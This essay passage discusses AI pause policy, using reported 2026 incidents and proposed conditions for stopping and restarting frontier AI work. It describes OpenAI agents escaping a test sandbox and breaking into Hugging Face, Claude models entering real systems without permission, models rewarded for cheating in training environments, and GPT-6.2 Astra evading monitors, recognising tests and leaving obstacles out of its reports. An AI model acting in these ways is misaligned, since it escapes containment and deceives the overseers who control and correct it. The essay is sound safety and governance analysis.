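Improving an AI adviser also carries a risk. A commenter points out to Dai that philosophers need to reason precisely, notice when they are confused, and turn confusion into useful questions. These are general abilities, so training AI in them might speed up the development of the systems people are worried about. Dai agrees that this is a major risk. He favors a pause, and treats improving AI philosophy as part of his plan B. The commenter prefers narrow tools that help researchers with their own thinking, but admits that an early attempt, JargonBot, didn't really work.

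AI can probably help sooner with warnings than with reassurance. If an AI adviser points out that nobody has tested whether lithium-7 stays inert, physicists can check the claim without trusting the adviser. Nobody could check a conclusion that uploads are conscious in this way, so people would have to decide whether to believe it. A government could therefore use AI to look for reasons to extend a pause long before it could rely on an AI's judgment to end one.

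## Set conditions for stopping and restarting

A government that pauses a technology should say in advance what would make it stop work and what would let work restart. Dai's advice to explain hidden dangers assumes that leaders hold back once they clearly see a problem. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic provided considerable evidence about this assumption in 2026, when both stopped or delayed important work several times.

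### Why AI companies stopped in 2026

The best-known pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their work, as they explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026).

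More stoppages followed in the autumn. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI had suspended training again in September. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the company had also cancelled a new version of Astra, its most advanced model. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a delay to his company's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

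| Company and month | What stopped | Trigger | How long | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month | New rules, and a fresh check of every repaired environment |
| Anthropic, July to August | Hacking tests on unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Models had entered real computer systems | Several weeks for most of the training | Better isolation, automatic blocking of escapes, and rules for outside testers |
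| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Better isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment standards |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | Repairs after a simulated attack, and no internet access |
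| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not stay reliably within its instructions or describe its work well enough | Permanent | None, but a successor came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | The first and most expensive stage of training its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security by January |

News reports differ on what triggered the September pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* attributes it to agents' unexpected behaviour towards government websites rather than to the research model's internet access.

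Most of these stoppages were partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August while its largest one waited. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during its November delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These pauses slowed the companies' AI development but did not halt it.

### Did anyone stop before there was a sign of danger?

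Some of the stoppages began without an accident. Anthropic started its April freeze because its own monitoring had found training environments that rewarded models for cheating. Staff flagged more than a tenth of the environments during the freeze. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, because early evidence suggested that the model might cross a "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company's safety framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

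The Astra case is encouraging for anyone who wants to write stopping conditions in advance, because OpenAI had a rule and followed it before Astra had attacked anybody. But the rule worked only because testers could measure the ability it covered.

Anthropic's November delay comes closest to a pause over an unseen risk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei denying that any incident, or credible concern about one, led to the delay. He wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. But after the summer's accidents, everyone in the industry knew about both problems. Anthropic admirably raised its standards for familiar dangers, but it did not stop because of a danger nobody had identified. None of the six stoppages in the table was a response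 to a risk that had shown no sign at all.

Hidden faults did get past the companies' tests. Anthropic admitted in its later assessment of the hacking incidents that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model the company had trained for long tasks saw kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and that the company paused access. Both companies went ahead while they couldn't see the problem and stopped some work once they could, as Dai would predict.

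### Do leaders always stop when a problem is plain?

Several readers of Dai's post doubt that leaders would stop even if a problem were obvious. One expects that competition would make them deploy an AI system even if someone clearly showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Another recalls that people once promised to keep advanced AI isolated, and that Microsoft then rushed out Sydney, the chatbot in its Bing search engine. This example is stronger evidence that Microsoft hurried than that it chose to ignore a known fault.

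A third reader attributes this to how companies release software. When they sold it on discs, a serious bug was expensive to fix. Now that programs run on servers, companies release them early, let users find the bugs and then send out a fix. A leader with this habit can fully understand a fault and still see no reason to wait. Releasing early is reasonable for a spreadsheet, but it could be disastrous if the first failure does permanent harm.

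GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the cancelled model, is a clearer example of a release with known faults. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to trick into breaking its rules, and adjusted which requests it would refuse.

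OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model described its work to users, yet GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6 in one similar respect. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than the cancelled version, and it did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests. OpenAI's leaders evidently thought the remaining faults were tolerable. Dai's prediction holds only if leaders both understand a problem and think it is serious enough to justify waiting.

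Similar accidents can also lead companies to different conclusions. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outgrew its safety work. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

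Anthropic once pledged to pause training if it could not make powerful models safe enough. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In November it delayed its next model anyway, although Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company may pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on that. Amodei describes the new measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

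The evidence from 2026 favours Dai only for problems that a company can fix quickly. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But the companies could expect to fix leaky test environments within weeks, and nobody has seen how their leaders would respond to an obvious problem that needed ten years of research. The record is also selective, because a company has more reason to announce a pause than that its leaders saw a serious problem and carried on.

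### When the reason for a pause disappears

Dai warns that a pause based on one problem loses its support once that problem appears solved, even if many others remain. OpenAI's September pause shows how quickly this can happen. The company paused because a model had reached the internet, so it had teams of AI agents look for ways to break out of its research environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and restarted, all within 11 days.

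The repairs may well have been good, but they dealt only with containment. Developers learned nothing from them about whether AI might corrupt people's values or make human workers unnecessary, and nobody had said the pause was about those dangers. In the example of the two teams that found 30 of an estimated 60 problems, a government that promised to lift its pause once developers fixed the known problems would lift it with an estimated 30 remaining.

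A problem can also appear solved when it is not. OpenAI said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This leaves open whether a harder route exists. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed the company's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

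Campaigners could give several reasons for a pause so that it doesn't depend on any single problem, but opponents would then attack the most speculative reason and use it to discredit the others. A pause based only on Dai's general warning that leaders are probably missing something might never end. A better approach would be to let development restart only after developers have fixed the known problems and independent teams have searched properly for others.

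### What three public proposals would catch

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and strong public support for doing so. In July 2026, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter calling for more coordination over the speed of AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

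| Proposal | Main terms | Hidden dangers it could catch | Hidden dangers it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Unknown dangers that only superintelligence would create | Slow harm from weaker AI, and mistakes that scientists and the public share |
| July 2026 letter | Coordination over pace | Risks that companies take because their rivals would | Dangers that no developer has noticed |
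| September 2026 essay | Outside evaluators inside companies, a pace set by democratic governments and industry, and safety talks with China | Faults that a company has reason to overlook | Mistakes that evaluators share with the company |

The ban in the October statement covers the widest range of dangers because it applies without anyone having to identify a danger first. If superintelligence had a flaw as unexpected as the reaction in the Castle Bravo bomb, the ban would prevent the accident for as long as the ban lasted. But it would not stop less capable AI systems from gradually taking over the economy.

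The statement's conditions for a restart would also fail in the uploading example, where the public was eager to go ahead. If most scientists had accepted the leading theory, a ban on uploading with the same terms would have been lifted, and everyone would have died. The statement could also fail in the opposite direction, because the temporary ban would become permanent if scientists never agreed.

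The coordination the letter calls for addresses the separate problem of competition. A company that sees a danger may carry on because it expects a competitor to, and an agreement among developers could remove that excuse. Anthropic supports a lawful, effective and verifiable mechanism for such coordination. It would help companies slow down together once they had a reason to, but someone would still have to find that reason. It would also give people time to look for hidden dangers, if they used the time that way.

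Amodei's evaluators would help catch faults that insiders can see but have reason to play down. In its review of training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from an automatic monitor as false alarms. An outsider with no deadline might have been more careful. Evaluators would be less likely to notice a philosophical mistake, because they and the companies tend to hire people with similar technical backgrounds. They would also struggle to notice the slow decline of institutions outside the company.

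In the November sequel, Amodei proposes laws to support these steps. Companies would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. An agency could block a model that passed a threshold of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he suggests no figures for the thresholds. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic has started with 14 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

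Such a delay would catch faults that appear soon after use begins. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day and takes 60 days to appear on average, 14 days of use would reveal it about 21 per cent of the time, and 90 days about 78 per cent. If it takes ten years on average, like the fastest asbestos diseases, 90 days would reveal it only about 2 per cent of the time.

Amodei's proposals depend on the belief that careful companies can make the risks very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that he asserts this belief more than he argues for it. The objection matters most for hidden dangers. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, which shows how much a determined search can uncover, but its engineers already knew what a security weakness looks like. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over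 safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei still thinks stopping AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, so nobody else can yet check whether that condition has been met.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the sequel with another idea, a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. The limit could prevent unknown dangers that arise only above it. It would require an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond the human level and would do nothing about dangers below the limit.

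### An illustrative set of conditions

Suppose a government has paused the training of AI systems above a certain level of ability. The conditions below are only examples, and their numbers are arbitrary.

1. **Known problems.** The regulator publishes a list of serious unsolved problems, with a test for each that would show whether developers had solved it. Outside evaluators run the tests and publish the results before any restart.
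2. **Missed problems.** Two teams with different training and different funders search separately for problems that are not on the list. They add the serious ones to it, and keep searching until they estimate that they have found nine-tenths of all the problems.
3. **Review date.** Every six months the regulator reports what people have learned during the pause and what they expect to learn next. The legislature then votes on whether to continue.
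4. **Limit.** The pause and the inspectors' special powers end after four years unless the legislature passes a new law. Any step that nobody could reverse still needs separate permission.

Training can restart once developers have passed every test and the search is complete. It can also restart if the legislature votes to end the pause, or when the four years end. If a serious problem appears after a restart, the regulator can stop the work again without waiting for the next review.

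A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the version before it. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by copying real work closely and changing the tests often. A worse difficulty is that some problems have no test. If the regulator's conditions for restarting include settling which AI systems are conscious, developers can never meet them, and if the conditions leave that question out, developers can restart without an answer. The regulator could instead deal with such questions when somebody asks permission for an irreversible step, such as creating an enormous population of digital minds.

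**How the search could fail.** Suppose one team finds 24 problems, the other finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16, or 30, and the teams have found 28 of them, which is enough to meet the condition. But if both teams have overlooked the same 10 philosophical problems, they have found only 28 of 40. Teams could also meet the condition by secretly comparing notes, because two identical lists of 20 would give an estimated total of 20, as if nothing were missing. The regulator should keep the teams apart and plant a few known flaws, including philosophical ones, to see whether the teams find them.

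After a six-month review, the regulator may have to report that nobody has found anything new. Voters might take this as proof that the technology is safe, even if nobody knew how to look for a flaw. The regulator should therefore state how likely the search was to find an existing flaw. Suppose people began with a 20 per cent suspicion of a serious flaw. A clean result from a search that would find such a flaw half the time should lower their suspicion to about 11 per cent. If the search would find it only one time in 20, their suspicion should stay at about 19 per cent. Legislators under pressure from companies may still ignore the difference.

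A four-year limit on the pause could fail because developers might buy chips and wait it out, or because a hidden problem might take much longer to solve. On Dai's illustrative curve, four years would raise the chance of solving a single problem only from 50 to about 62 per cent. A legislature could extend the pause, but if it did so every time, the limit would have no effect.

The rule about irreversible steps would still protect people after the pause, but only if somebody recognised the step. It might never apply if a society gradually stopped needing human workers and voters, because no single decision would look irreversible. The regulator could reduce this risk by putting labour's share of national income on the list from the start, with a threshold for stopping.
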